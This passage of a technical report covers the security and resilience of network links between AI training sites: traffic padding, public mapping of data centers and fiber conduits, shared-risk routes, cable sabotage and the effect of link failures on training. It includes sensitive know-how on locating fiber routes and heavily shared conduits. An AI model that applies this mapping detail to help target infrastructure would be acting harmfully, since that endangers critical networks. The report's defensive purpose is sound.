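| After computation | 3.2 Tbps | 20 seconds | 75% |
| After computation | 1.6 Tbps | 25 seconds | 60% |
| After computation | 0.8 Tbps | 35 seconds | 43% |
| During the 10-second backward pass | 1.6 Tbps | Just over 15 seconds | About 33% |
| Throughout the next step | 1.07 Tbps | 15 seconds | None |
| Throughout the next step | 0.8 Tbps | 20 seconds | None |

In the last row, the run is as fast as the original one but needs a quarter of the link capacity and almost no chaff. But the software has to send each step's gradients while the chips work on the next batch, and apply them one step late. The model then learns from slightly outdated gradients, so the developer would have to check that this does not harm training. Methods that send less data would also reduce the rate that the tunnel has to maintain.

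A tunnel with no spare capacity also has to delay gradients to send a checkpoint. At 0.8 Tbps, a 14 TB checkpoint would delay them by 140 seconds. At 1.2 Tbps, with the gradient exchange still spread over the next step, chaff would make up 11% of the traffic. The checkpoint could be sent in place of the chaff in about 14 minutes, without delaying a step.

### Who pays for the chaff?

Meier and colleagues assume that the organization has a guaranteed amount of bandwidth, so ditto's chaff uses only capacity that nobody else needs, and ditto always sends real packets first. Xie and colleagues instead count chaff as overhead. They calculate that ditto would add 149% to 346% to the traffic of three popular websites, and about two seconds to the transfer time of each recording over a 100 Mbps home connection.

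Constant-rate padding doesn't raise the price of a leased wavelength, because the company pays the same whether the link is full or idle. No other customer can use the spare capacity, so the padding doesn't take bandwidth from anyone else. A company that uses dark fiber has already bought the optical equipment, so its main extra cost is an encryptor that can generate packets at the full rate.

On a metered network, the company pays for every byte. At a hypothetical price of one cent per gigabyte, the gradients in the two-site example would cost about $17 million over 100 days, counting both directions. Filling the rest of the link with chaff would add about $52 million at 3.2 Tbps, but almost nothing at 0.8 Tbps with full overlap.

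Chaff on a congested shared network also delays other people's packets and may cause the network to drop some of the company's own. Hopps therefore restricts the fixed-rate mode to paths that the user fully controls. On other paths, the tunnel has to slow down during congestion, which could leave too little capacity for the gradients.

### What still leaks?

A constant-rate tunnel hides the training step, the size of each exchange and any pause in the run that leaves the link working. An observer can still learn several things:

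- **The endpoints.** The outer addresses stay readable, and the chosen rate sets an upper limit on how much data the sites can exchange.
- **Changes of rate.** If an operator doubles the rate when a larger model starts training, the observer learns that something has changed. Starting the tunnel on the first day of a run and stopping it on the last reveals the run's dates. It is better to choose a rate well in advance and keep it between runs.
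- **Congestion.** A tunnel that adjusts to congestion has a visible sending rate. This is harmless if other customers cause the congestion. But if the operator sends some gradients outside the tunnel on the same path, the tunnel may slow down at every exchange and reveal the step length.
- **Outages.** When a cable breaks or an encryptor fails, the packets stop. Chaff cannot hide this.
- **Traffic outside the protected section.** The padding disappears wherever a device opens the tunnel. With Ethernet privacy protection on each hop, an intruder in an intermediate router can see the original traffic pattern.

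Meier and colleagues explain that someone with access to machines inside a site could also estimate how busy a ditto tunnel is by sending packets of a particular size and measuring how many the tunnel delays or drops. By choosing sizes that need a lot of padding, the intruder could crowd out other traffic. An administrator of the switch could turn ditto off.

The sending device must also treat chaff (dummy bytes) like real data when the network loses a packet. Sabzi and colleagues point out that if the device resends only real data, an attacker can drop packets and see which ones carried it. NetShaper prevents this by sending both through the same transport protocol. It also allows a fixed time for preparing each batch, because software may need longer when there is real data to copy. The team says an ordinary desktop computer may occasionally exceed that time.

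### Padding and guidance on model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is about preventing the theft and misuse of advanced AI models' weights. Padding is a secondary measure for that purpose because traffic analysis cannot recover the weights. However, a constant-rate tunnel would close the covert channels that use packet size and timing.

A developer that wants to hide when it trains, or roughly how large a model is, should list this as a separate requirement, because protection against theft may not include it. The requirement has to specify both padding and a constant sending rate, because a supplier could claim to support RFC 9347 with software that packs packets together but provides neither.

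## How much of the sites and fiber routes can be mapped from public sources?

Padding can hide when two sites exchange data, but not the buildings or the cable between them. Attackers who want to tap or cut the link need to know where it runs, and so do customers who want to know what could break it. Public sources are much more useful for some of their questions than for others.

| Question | Main public evidence | How good the answer is |
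|---|---|---|
| Where is the data center? | News reports, satellite images, permits | Very good for the largest sites |
| How big is it, and what does it do? | Cooling equipment, generator permits, company statements | Power usually within a factor of 1.4, but often no reliable information about users or work |
| Which fiber route reaches it? | Carriers' maps, records of permission to lay cable | Fairly good for carriers' long-distance routes, poor for private links and local stretches |
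| Which sites work together on one run? | Company announcements | No better than what the company chooses to say |

### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centers

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group compiles its public database of large AI data centers. The group usually gets its first lead from a news report, company announcement or social media post, and then looks for the site in satellite images. For example, after learning that Amazon was building in a county in Mississippi, the staff searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there by their similarity to an Amazon data center in Indiana.

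A data center can look much like a warehouse from above, so Epoch looks for a combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Local permits often provide the missing details. A developer normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may give the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and the capacity of each generator.

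To estimate a site's size, Epoch counts the cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that the chips use turns into heat:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power used by the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. In one image of a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW.

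Most estimates are less exact. Epoch calculates that the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of its estimate 80% of the time. For an estimate of 300 MW, that range is about 214 to 420 MW, so the method can tell a very large site from a medium one but cannot detect a modest expansion. Misidentified equipment causes bigger errors. Epoch's staff once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and its model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

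Epoch is less certain about the chips inside a site. If the owner has not disclosed their type, Epoch infers it from the chips the owner was acquiring at the time. It often cannot tell who rents the computing power, because AI developers and cloud companies keep those arrangements secret. The cooling units also look the same whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reaches similar conclusions, though its author also worked on Epoch's database. It finds that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown sites or monitoring sites once they are running. Images can also expose false claims. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates,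 were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

Epoch estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller or older data centers and in countries where Epoch has looked less closely. A new site large enough for a frontier training run would be hard to hide in the United States, where it needs permits and a lot of power.

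### How the InterTubes team mapped the fiber

Satellites cannot see buried cable, so researchers have to map it from documents. Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015), in *InterTubes*, built a map of the long-distance fiber in the continental United States in four steps:

1. They collected the maps of nine carriers that had published the exact geography of their cables. These gave them 512 conduits.
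2. They checked these routes against public records, such as environmental impact statements, agreements with local governments and leases between carriers. The records also showed where several carriers' cables followed the same path.
3. They added 11 carriers whose maps showed which cities they connected but not how the cables got there. The team provisionally placed each of these links along the nearest known road or railway.
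4. They searched public records again to confirm or correct the provisional routes.

The finished map has 542 conduits connecting 273 cities. The 11 carriers in the third step used 347 conduits, all but 30 of which were already on the map. A carrier that withholds its routes may therefore hide little if its cables follow routes that other carriers publish. The true overlap could be smaller, because the third step started by placing unknown cables along known corridors, and later checks may not have corrected every mistake.

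The records are useful because cable builders need permission to cross other people's land, and the agreements often end up in public files. Most routes follow roads, fewer follow railways, and some follow pipelines. The team thinks its method could be reproduced in other countries with similar records.

Durairajan and colleagues write that their map of long-distance U.S. internet cables is incomplete and unsuitable for questions that need local detail, so it would not show how a cable gets from a long-distance route to a particular building. Internet Hall of Fame's *113,000 Miles of Cable Power the U.S. Internet* (2016) describes it as the first map to show all the country's long-distance cables. Some of the carriers' maps were already several years old in 2015.

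The map's main weakness for tracing links between AI training sites is that its 20 companies include none of the large cloud operators that now build such links. If an operator leases dark fiber from one of the 20, the map may show the conduit, but not that the operator is using it.

*InterTubes* also gives little information about the accuracy of individual routes. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) later compared the map's published conduit lengths with lengths obtained separately. Many were close, but others differed significantly, partly because some pairs of cities had more than one fiber route.

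### What routing data, databases and delays add

Durairajan and colleagues also used traceroute, a program that reveals the routers on a packet's path. It sends packets that expire after one router, then two, then three, and each router that discards one may send back an error message containing its address. Router names often include an abbreviation for a city, which helps researchers place the routers on a map.

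The team overlaid about 4.9 million traceroutes from early 2014 on its fiber map to estimate which conduits carried the most traffic. Router names in the traceroutes also revealed carriers that were missing from the documents. On one route where the map showed 18 carriers, the names pointed to another 13.

Traceroute finds routers but not the cables between them, so if an operator's optical equipment carries a signal through three cities without a router, none of the three appears in the results. Some carriers also use label-switched tunnels that can hide routers, though the team saw few signs of them. A private link with no publicly reachable addresses does not show up because an outsider has nowhere to send a packet. The public routing announcements that reveal a tunnel's network contain no information about conduits.

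Interconnection databases list the buildings where networks can connect to each other, and they are fairly complete for commercial buildings. Slides on *InterTubes* refer to about 2,000 such facilities and data centers in the map's 273 cities. A listing can show that a carrier and a cloud company are both in a building, but two companies that connect privately, or one company that joins two of its own sites, don't need to list the link.

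Delay measurements can limit how long a route is. Light travels about 200 km through fiber in a millisecond, so if a message takes 13 milliseconds to cross a link and return, the fiber is at most 1,300 km long. For two sites a distance *D* apart and a route no longer than *L*, the farthest the cable can stray from the straight line between them is:

*h* = ½ × √(*L*² − *D*²)

If the two sites are 1,100 km apart and *L* is 1,300 km, *h* is about 346 km. The cable could be anywhere in a region almost 700 km wide, so the measurement cannot locate it. It can only help choose between routes already mapped, and only if their lengths differ enough.

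An outsider usually cannot measure the delay on a private link, but the customer can measure it to check the carrier's route. If the carrier promised a 1,200 km route but a round trip takes 15 milliseconds, the signal may be taking a much longer path, and the customer should ask why.

### How much does Microsoft disclose?

Outsiders know that Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta can work together because Microsoft announced it. The company also said it would eventually connect other sites under construction, and that the network would support OpenAI and Microsoft's own AI teams. In a second post, Microsoft added that the network includes earlier generations of its AI supercomputers.

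The posts are much less specific about the cable. They do not name its route, the carriers or the places where the signal is amplified, and say only that the network connects sites "many states away" from each other. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* gives the distance as roughly 700 miles (1,100 km), which anyone who knows where the two sites are can measure on a map. The fiber is at least that long and probably longer.

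Microsoft acquired the repurposed part of the fiber years earlier, so older carrier maps might show some of the route, but nothing in the posts indicates which sections.

The most precise figure in the announcement, 120,000 miles of fiber, does not help locate anything either. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that all of it was inside the Atlanta facility, but Microsoft was describing a national network. The total is larger than the 113,000 miles of cable on the entire *InterTubes* map, which is another reason to think Microsoft counted each strand separately.

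An outsider would need other evidence to learn whether a particular run used both sites, such as the timing of traffic on the link or an order in a carrier's internal inventory. A map of data centers would not help. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Centers* groups buildings with the same owner or operator into one data center if they are close together, usually less than 10 km apart, and notes that they "may or may not be networked together".

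### The dispute over publishing maps

Researchers, companies and officials have argued for more than 20 years about whether maps of this kind should be public. Blumenfeld (2003) reported in *The Washington Post* that Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, had combined a map of the US fiber network with one of American businesses. He could select a bank and see which communication lines entered the building, and he used mathematical models to find the most critical links.

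Blumenfeld wrote that Gorman had used public material from the internet. George Mason University (2003) said that Gorman and his adviser, Laurie Schintler, had also bought data from companies. None of it was classified, but the combined result alarmed many people who saw it. Richard Clarke, who had recently left his post as White House cyberterrorism chief, said that Gorman and his professor should burn the dissertation once it was graded. An official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) called the project "a cookbook" for exploiting the country's weaknesses.

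Michael Vatis, the first director of the National Infrastructure Protection Center, accepted that there was a dangerous period between exposing a weakness and fixing it, but did not believe secrecy would work as a strategy. That period can be long for fiber, because a carrier may need years to get permission for a new route and build it.

Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told WNYC Studios' *PhDisaster* that the government could not classify private research unless it concerned nuclear weapons. He also argued that a terrorist would not need a dissertation to find a vulnerable target. An attacker could find a cable without one, but Gorman's models also ranked the links by importance, which would be much harder to do alone.

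The map was useful to defenders even though Gorman did not publish it. When he and Schintler showed it to technology executives from large financial companies, some suggested not letting the laptop that held it leave the building. The executives had not realized how much their systems depended on one another, and they decided to hold a simulated attack exercise with the telecom industry.

According to Rappaport in *On the Map*, Gorman eventually published his dissertation and put the more sensitive findings in a separate report. In 2006 he and two professors founded a mapping company, and DHS became one of its main clients.

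Twelve years after the controversy, Durairajan and colleagues published their national map and made the data available through a DHS portal. They also listed the conduits that appeared most often in their traceroutes. They were more cautious about calculating how many cuts would split the national network in two, because of the security implications. They published because many carriers share the same conduits and could reduce the risk this creates by adding a few well-chosen routes.

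Public information about data centers has also helped people check what companies are doing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its Memphis site, but aerial photographs from 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October 2025 showed 12.

### What do US rules keep confidential?

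The rules depend on the type of infrastructure and who holds the data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) gave owners of undersea cables until September 2026 to submit the exact routes of their existing cables. Under a rule in the FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), the agency does not routinely make these routes public. The rule does not apply to fiber on land, such as a route between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

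Carriers must also report large outages to the FCC. A network operator recalled on the NANOG mailing list that these reports were originally public and that the agency later put them online. The FCC now presumes that they are confidential, for reasons of national security and commercial competition. As a result, customers cannot use them to compare how often two carriers' cables have failed.

When companies voluntarily give the federal government information about critical infrastructure for security purposes and mark it properly, the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* exempts it from freedom of information requests. The protection also overrides state disclosure laws when federal officials pass the information to a state, according to the Justice Department's *Homeland Security Law Contains New Exemption 3 Statute* (2003).

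Infrastructure owners wanted this protection because they did not trust existing law to keep their data secret. Public interest groups objected that it was too broad and could shield companies from lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*. The law does not remove permits and leases from the public files that *InterTubes* used.

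Some data has become harder to find for reasons unrelated to security. In August 2025 DHS closed HIFLD Open, a portal with about 300 public datasets on infrastructure such as power plants and hospitals. Project Geospatial's *The Phoenix Project* reports that the department said hosting it was "no longer a priority for their mission". Most of the data is still available from the agencies that produced it, and Data Rescue Project's *Federal GIS Data Saved and Archived* describes a copy saved just before the closure. A separate portal for approved users, HIFLD Secure, remained open, according to NAPSG Foundation's *Navigating the HIFLD Transition* (2025).

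Restricting access would probably hinder an amateur saboteur more than a state, which may be able to steal a carrier's own records. It would also hinder customers. A reasonable compromise is to publish which cities each route connects and which carriers use it, but give exact locations only to regulators and to customers under a confidentiality agreement. A company leasing a link between training sites can already ask for exact locations in its contract, and it should do so for the full path of every cable it leases, including the last stretch into each building, where public maps are least reliable.

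## When do two separate routes fail together?

A backup route can fail along with the main one if both depend on the same structure or equipment. Engineers call a set of links that one event can disable together a shared-risk group. All the fibers in a conduit form such a group, as do links that cross the same bridge, enter a building through the same duct or rely on the same power supply. One link can belong to dozens of groups.

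A carrier knows where its own cables run, so it can keep a main circuit and its backup out of the same group. Customers rarely have that information. *Disjoint in Name Only* (Sahoo and Acharya, 2026) explains that two circuits can come from different companies and share no router, yet lie in the same trench.

### How do circuits from two carriers end up in one conduit?

Digging a trench costs far more than the fiber in it, so carriers share trenches. Durairajan and colleagues describe a conduit that Qwest started along the coast between Los Angeles and San Francisco. AT&T, Sprint, MCI and WilTel bought or leased portions of it and pulled their own cables through.

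Carriers also lease strands from each other. Cox, a cable company, used Level 3's fiber between Ocala and Gainesville in Florida. A customer who ordered one circuit from each company on that stretch could have received two strands of the same cable.

Geography can also make separate routes share a path. A mountain range or a wide river may have only one or two practical crossings, which every carrier uses. The ends of a route are another weak point, because two cables that stay apart for 1,000 km may still enter the data center through the same duct.

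Routes that were separate when the customer bought them can also end up sharing a path later. A carrier may move a circuit to retire old equipment, to combine two networks after a merger or to get around a damaged cable. If its engineers put the backup on the main circuit's path as a temporary repair and never move it back, both circuits keep working and the customer notices nothing until a cut on that path disables both.

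### How much of the US long-haul network is shared?

Durairajan and colleagues counted how many of the 20 carriers on their *InterTubes* map used each of its 542 conduits:

| Carriers using the conduit | Share of conduits |
|---|---|
| At least 2 | 90% |
| At least 3 | 63% |
| At least 4 | 54% |
| At least 18 | 2% (12 conduits) |

The conduits between Salt Lake City and Denver, Phoenix and Tucson, and Philadelphia and New York each had 19 of the 20.

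These figures make it very unlikely that a long route avoids all shared conduits, though they do not give the chance that two particular routes overlap. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* gives a median length of 167 km for the conduits on the map, so a route of 1,100 km would use about seven conduits of that length.

The count may overstate sharing, because the team assumed that cables along the same right-of-way share a conduit, when some may lie in adjacent ones. A flood that washes out the road would break the cables in both conduits, but a small excavator might hit only one. The exact path was also unknown for 31 links, which were only 6% of the total but made up a third of the map's fiber distance.

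On average, Suddenlink, EarthLink and Level 3 shared their conduits with the fewest other carriers, while XO, NTT and Deutsche Telekom shared theirs with the most. Suddenlink's low average was misleading, though, because it had few alternative paths and depended on heavily shared conduits to reach some places.

The map dates from 2015. Conduits stay in the ground for decades, so heavy sharing has probably persisted, but the exact percentages are out of date.

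Sahoo and Acharya's measurements are much newer, from August 2026, but cover buildings and undersea cables rather than conduits on land. For each pair among 47 network operators, they divided the number of buildings that both operators list by the number that at least one lists. The average was 0.094 for operators in the same region and 0.024 for operators in different regions. In 153 of the 1,081 possible pairs, both operators listed the same campus in Marseille. A fire there could affect both operators in a pair, though a listing does not show that a particular customer's circuits pass through the building.

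The share of undersea cable pairs on the same intercontinental corridor that come ashore within 25 km of each other ranged from 31% across the Atlantic to 100% on the East Asia and India–Gulf corridors. In the Red Sea it was 81%.

This rule picked out 10 of the 11 pairs of cables that were damaged together in 2024. That is weaker support than it looks, because the rule fits four in five cable pairs in the Red Sea and so would match most damaged pairs there by chance.

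### How much downtime does a shared stretch cause?

Suppose the two-site training run has a main route and a backup, with these assumptions:

- Each route is 1,100 km long.
- Each suffers three cuts a year, which are equally likely anywhere along it.
- Each repair takes 12 hours.
- Cuts on separate stretches have nothing to do with each other.

One route is then down for 3 × 12 = 36 hours a year, or 0.41% of the time. If the routes share nothing, the backup is down for 0.41% of the main route's 36 hours:

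36 × 36 ÷ 8,760 = 0.148 hours, or about 9 minutes a year

That is a long-run average. In practice, the sites would lose both routes about once in 40 years, for 6 hours on average.

Now suppose the two routes share a conduit for a tenth of their length, or 110 km. That stretch averages 0.3 cuts a year, and each cut stops both routes for 12 hours, for a total of 3.6 hours a year. Overlapping cuts on the separate stretches add about 7 minutes. The sites lose both routes for about 3.7 hours a year, 25 times as long as before, with a double failure roughly every three years.

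| Shared part of each route | Time per year with both routes down |
|---|---|
| None | 9 minutes |
| 1% (11 km) | 30 minutes |
| 5% (55 km) | 1.9 hours |
| 10% (110 km) | 3.7 hours |
| All of it | 36 hours |

Even 11 km of shared conduit more than triples the downtime. Sahoo and Acharya propose an index of this overlap that divides the risk-weighted resources two paths share by all the resources either path uses. If every kilometer had equal weight, the routes in the 10% case would score only 110 ÷ 2,090, or about 0.05. Two routes can therefore score close to zero even when their shared conduit accounts for most of the risk. They do not calculate the index for real routes, because only the carriers have the data.

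The 12-hour repair time is reasonable for land cables. When vandals pulled down cables in Asheville, North Carolina, in August 2026, Spectrum took about 13.5 hours to restore service fully, based on times in Asheville Daily Planet's *Spectrum outage in Buncombe County linked to vandalism*. After another attack, in Santa Clarita, California, Spectrum crews repaired more than 700 fibers the same day, according to CBS News' *Spectrum restores service in Santa Clarita*.

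The figure of three cuts a year is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend on it. With one cut a year, separate routes would be down together for about 1 minute, and routes that share a tenth of their length for about 1.2 hours, so sharing would increase joint downtime by an even larger factor.

Assuming that cuts are equally likely everywhere probably understates the harm of routes sharing a path, because routes tend to converge near cities and buildings, where people also dig more often.

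### Who cuts cables on land?

Telecom companies counted 18,327 incidents of theft and vandalism against US communications networks in 2025, about 50 a day and 59% more than in 2024. The incidents disrupted service for 11.8 million customers, according to NCTA's *Attacks on Critical Communications Infrastructure Hit Record Highs in 2025*. More than half of the incidents were in California and Texas. USTelecom's *Protecting Critical Communications Infrastructure* (2026) lists the resale value of scrap metal among the causes.

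NCTA and USTelecom are trade associations that want tougher penalties, and their count relies on what companies report. News stories and an FCC commissioner's speech have since repeated their data, but this does not confirm it independently. The count also cannot show how often a long-distance route is cut, because it includes local lines and copper cables, leaves out damage from accidental digging, and gives no total length of cable to divide by.

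Thieves looking for copper often cut fiber-optic cables, which contain no copper. In July 2026, somebody climbed up to a line in Georgetown, Texas, and sawed through six of Optimum's fiber-optic cables. About 20,000 people lost their internet connection, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Thousands of WilCo residents without internet due to damage, theft*. Some T-Mobile customers also lost service, because several of T-Mobile's cell sites depended on another company's fiber line. A household with Optimum internet and a T-Mobile phone as a backup could have lost both.

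On 21 September 2026, a construction crew working for New Jersey Transit accidentally cut a fiber line near New Brunswick that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used for air traffic control. The FAA halted arrivals at the three main New York airports, Philadelphia and Boston, and flights were disrupted for about eight hours. New Jersey Transit said the crew was digging 10 feet from the utility markings, according to Khaleej Times' *Thousands of US flights disrupted as telecom line outage hit airports* (2026). The US transportation secretary initially blamed a crew from Amtrak, which denied responsibility. Kriegstein (2026) reported the next day in *Flight fiasco lingers as delays at JFK, LaGuardia and EWR persist* that New Jersey Transit was investigating whether Verizon or another contractor had put the markings in the wrong place.

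The Straits Times' *US FAA says error messages in telecommunications circuit prompted shift to backup* reports that the main circuit had been producing error messages, so the FAA switched to the backup on 20 September to let a contractor look for the fault. The crew cut the backup the next day. None of these reports mentions a shared conduit, so the two routes may have been physically separate. They failed together because maintenance had left only one in use.

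The same thing could happen to a training link. If the operator shuts down one route for maintenance for a total of five days a year, the other route will be down for about 30 minutes of that time on average, more than three times the 9 minutes calculated above. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping maintenance periods short and asking other carriers to postpone work on the remaining route.

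### Cable damage in the Red Sea and the Baltic

Several cables in the Red Sea failed together in February 2024. US officials blamed the anchor of the *Rubymar*, a cargo ship whose crew had abandoned it after a Houthi missile strike. The damage to the cables may have been unintended. Sahoo and Acharya list the systems SEA-ME-WE-5 and AAE-1 among the pairs damaged there. Both come ashore near Jeddah and at Abu Talat in Egypt, so a customer who bought capacity on one as a backup for the other risked losing both at either place.

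In November 2024, two Baltic cables, C-Lion1 and BCS East–West, failed about 18 hours apart. Their landing points are 357 km from each other, so a map of landing points would not have shown that both were at risk from the same event. The suspected cause was a Chinese ship, the *Yi Peng 3*, which had apparently dragged its anchor over both cables. Swedish investigators could not establish whether the crew did so on purpose.

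Timing can help show that two cuts have a common cause. If two unrelated routes each suffered three cuts a year, both would be cut within 18 hours of each other only about once in 27 years. But timing is weak evidence of intent, because a ship that drags its anchor by accident can break two cables in a day as easily as one that does so on purpose.

### Accident, theft or sabotage?

The cause of a cut often remains uncertain for days, and sometimes permanently. On 7 September 2026, AT&T's internet service failed in parts of Dallas for several hours. A hacking group called APT Iran claimed responsibility, but AT&T said it had "no evidence to support that claim" and blamed an attempted cable theft, according to FOX 4's *Iranian hacker group claims responsibility for Dallas internet outage*.

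Outsiders had little information that day. IBTimes Australia's *AT&T Down?* describes complaints from Texas, Louisiana and Kansas, and one from a user in California who also had trouble with YouTube and Gmail. A tropical storm had hit the region four days earlier. AT&T's status page showed no broad outage. Later that week, the hackers repeated their claim and added that they had broken into a Texas water utility. Tech Times UK's *Iran Hackers Claim They Crippled AT&T in Texas* (2026) still called the claim unverified.

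AT&T's explanation is more likely. Cable theft is common in Texas, and a hacking group gains publicity from claiming an outage whether or not it caused one. However, outsiders cannot inspect AT&T's network logs, so they partly have to trust its account. A saboteur could also pass off an attack as theft, because a cut and abandoned cable looks much the same whether it was left by a saboteur or by a thief who found no copper. Arrests can settle whether a cut was theft or sabotage. CBS News' *Amador County arrests made after fiber lines cut, triggering AT&T outage* reports that police in the California county found cut and stripped fiber near a parked vehicle, and that the suspects came out of the woods several hours later.

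Accidents and thefts on separate routes are mostly unrelated, so the 9-minute figure is a fair estimate for them. But a saboteur who knows both routes can cut them on the same night, however far apart they are, so multiplying the two failure probabilities doesn't give a meaningful estimate for sabotage. Separating the routes still helps, because the saboteur has to find and reach two places.

### What can a buyer demand?

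Buyers have the most leverage before they sign. They can ask for four things:

| Demand | What to specify | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Route maps | The exact path of each circuit, including bridges, amplifier huts and building entrances | The carrier may not know the exact path of strands it leases from others |
| Contractual diversity | A minimum distance between the routes, with every exception listed | The carrier may accept a penalty and leave the routes as they are |
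| Notice of rerouting | Advance notice of planned moves with a right to refuse, and prompt notice after emergencies | The carrier's own supplier may move the strands without telling it |
| Failover tests | Switching off each route in turn while the link carries real traffic | A backup can pass the test and still share a conduit with the main route |

When a customer buys routes from two carriers, neither carrier can normally see the other's maps, so neither can promise that the routes are separate. The customer has to get both maps, probably under confidentiality agreements, and compare them. A single carrier can check both routes itself and guarantee the distance between them, but both routes then depend on that carrier's management systems, where one mistake or one intruder could take them down together. For a large training run, two carriers seem better than one if both fully disclose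 their routes. If nobody has compared the routes, a single carrier that guarantees separation is better.

Even full access to maps may not be enough. In *Academic Paper*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Donelan (2015) recalls an investigation of route diversity by ATIS, a telecom industry body. ATIS used carriers' private maps and also had staff check the cables on the ground. A customer can also send someone to check the riskiest points, the bridges and building entrances.

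The customer can also keep measuring the delay after the contract starts. If the backup's round-trip time suddenly rises by 0.5 milliseconds and stays there, the circuit has probably moved to a path about 50 km longer. Two circuits with nearly the same delay may be worth checking for a shared path, though parallel routes can have equal lengths without sharing anything.

Each outage helps show whether two circuits share something. If both lose their signal within the same second, they almost certainly do. The customer's own equipment can record this far more clearly than public routing data can. Sahoo and Acharya searched the public data for networks that lost routes in the same minute after a known cable failure. They found no matches among 12 pairs that should have shown one, while randomly shifting the timing produced a match 44% of the time.

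Testing matters most for a backup that normally carries no traffic. If nobody monitored the backup between monthly tests, a cut would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. At three cuts a year, the backup would be down about an eighth of the time, and both routes would be down together for over four hours a year, even if they shared nothing. Sending some real traffic over both routes all the time avoids this, because a failure on either shows up at once.

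### What do dark fiber and self-built fiber change?

A carrier can remotely move a wavelength to another path. To move dark fiber, a crew has to cut and splice the strands, which interrupts the customer's signal. The customer can test its strands with an optical time-domain reflectometer (OTDR) to detect a route change without relying on the provider. This makes dark fiber the better choice for keeping routes separate over time, but strands from two providers can still lie in the same conduit.

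An owner that builds its own cable knows exactly where it runs and can choose the path, as long as it can get permission to dig there. But the owner also has to keep repair crews and spare cable ready along the whole route, which a carrier would otherwise provide.

Building a whole second route may be unnecessary. For the 12 most heavily shared conduits on the *InterTubes* map, Durairajan and colleagues looked for paths through conduits with fewer carriers. A carrier could get nearly all the possible reduction in sharing by adding one or two conduits it had not used before. Similarly, if the company leased or built a separate path around the 110 km shared by the routes between its two training sites, the expected time with both routes down would fall from 3.7 hours a year to about 9 minutes.

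## What happens to a training run when its link fails, slows or is attacked?

A cut in the link stops a synchronous run at the next exchange, because neither site can finish a step without the other's gradients. In the two-site example, a step takes 20 seconds, so a four-hour cut sets the run back 720 steps, or about 0.17% of a 100-day run. If the two sites have 100,000 GPUs in total, at an assumed $2.50 per GPU per hour, the idle time costs $1 million. A 12-hour repair would set the run back 2,160 steps and cost $3 million in idle time.

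### Waiting, restarting or continuing with one site

Each site has a full copy of the model in memory, so cutting the link destroys nothing, and the simplest response is to wait. But if the cut interrupts an exchange, site A may have received all of site B's gradients while B received only part of A's. If A then updates its model and B doesn't, the two copies no longer match. To prevent this, both sites can confirm that they have all the gradients before either updates.

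Training software often treats an exchange that stalls for longer than a set time as a fault and shuts the job down. Engineers then restart it from the last checkpoint. Suppose the time limit is one minute, a restart takes 10 minutes, and the engineers save a checkpoint every half hour, so that a restart loses 15 minutes of work on average. A two-minute outage then sets the run back about 26 minutes, or 78 steps, instead of the 6 steps it would lose if the software waited. A longer time limit would avoid this, but it would also leave the chips idle for longer after a real crash.

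The third option is to continue with fewer machines. Site A can process both halves of the batch, one after the other. Each step then takes 30 seconds, with no exchange, so A completes 480 steps in four hours and the run loses 240 steps to the cut instead of 720. When the link returns, A sends B the current state of the model as a 14 TB checkpoint, which takes 35 seconds.

Engineers compare such options by goodput, the share of available computing time spent on useful training. Goodput is 75% in the normal run, where the chips compute for 15 seconds in every 20. It falls to 50% when one site works alone, and to zero when both sites wait.

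Site A can only do this if it has a complete model and the training data for both halves of the batch. Meta usually spreads each copy of the model over several buildings. With that method, an isolated site would have to load the missing parts from a local checkpoint and fit them onto fewer chips. Losing half the chips at once is a much bigger change than the single-GPU failures that Salpekar and colleagues' system handles.

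### How much does lost capacity cost?

A fault may disable only some of the eight wavelengths. The exchange then takes longer, but the computation still takes 15 seconds.

| Wavelengths working | Capacity each way | Step length | Training throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2 Tbps | 20 seconds | None |
| 6 | 2.4 Tbps | 21.7 seconds | 8% |
| 4 | 1.6 Tbps | 25 seconds | 20% |
| 2 | 0.8 Tbps | 35 seconds | 43% |
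| 1 | 0.4 Tbps | 55 seconds | 64% |

Halving the capacity therefore reduces throughput by only a fifth. Below about 1.07 Tbps, a third of the original capacity, a step takes more than 30 seconds and site A would be faster alone. An operator could program the run to switch to site A alone at that point.

The slowdown can be much smaller if the sites exchange gradients throughout the backward pass. In that case, 1.6 Tbps is enough, and losing half the wavelengths barely slows the run.

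How much a degraded link slows training also depends on how engineers divide the work between sites. Li and colleagues reduced bandwidth in their tests by taking 32, 40 or 44 of the 48 links between two clusters out of service, much like a partial failure. For the 17-billion-parameter model, data parallelism and a pipeline split performed similarly until bandwidth fell to about a quarter of its full level. Below that, the pipeline split was clearly slower. The method normally stays fixed for the whole run, as Jiang and colleagues note, so an operator cannot easily switch when a cable breaks.

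### Why does a little packet loss cost so much?

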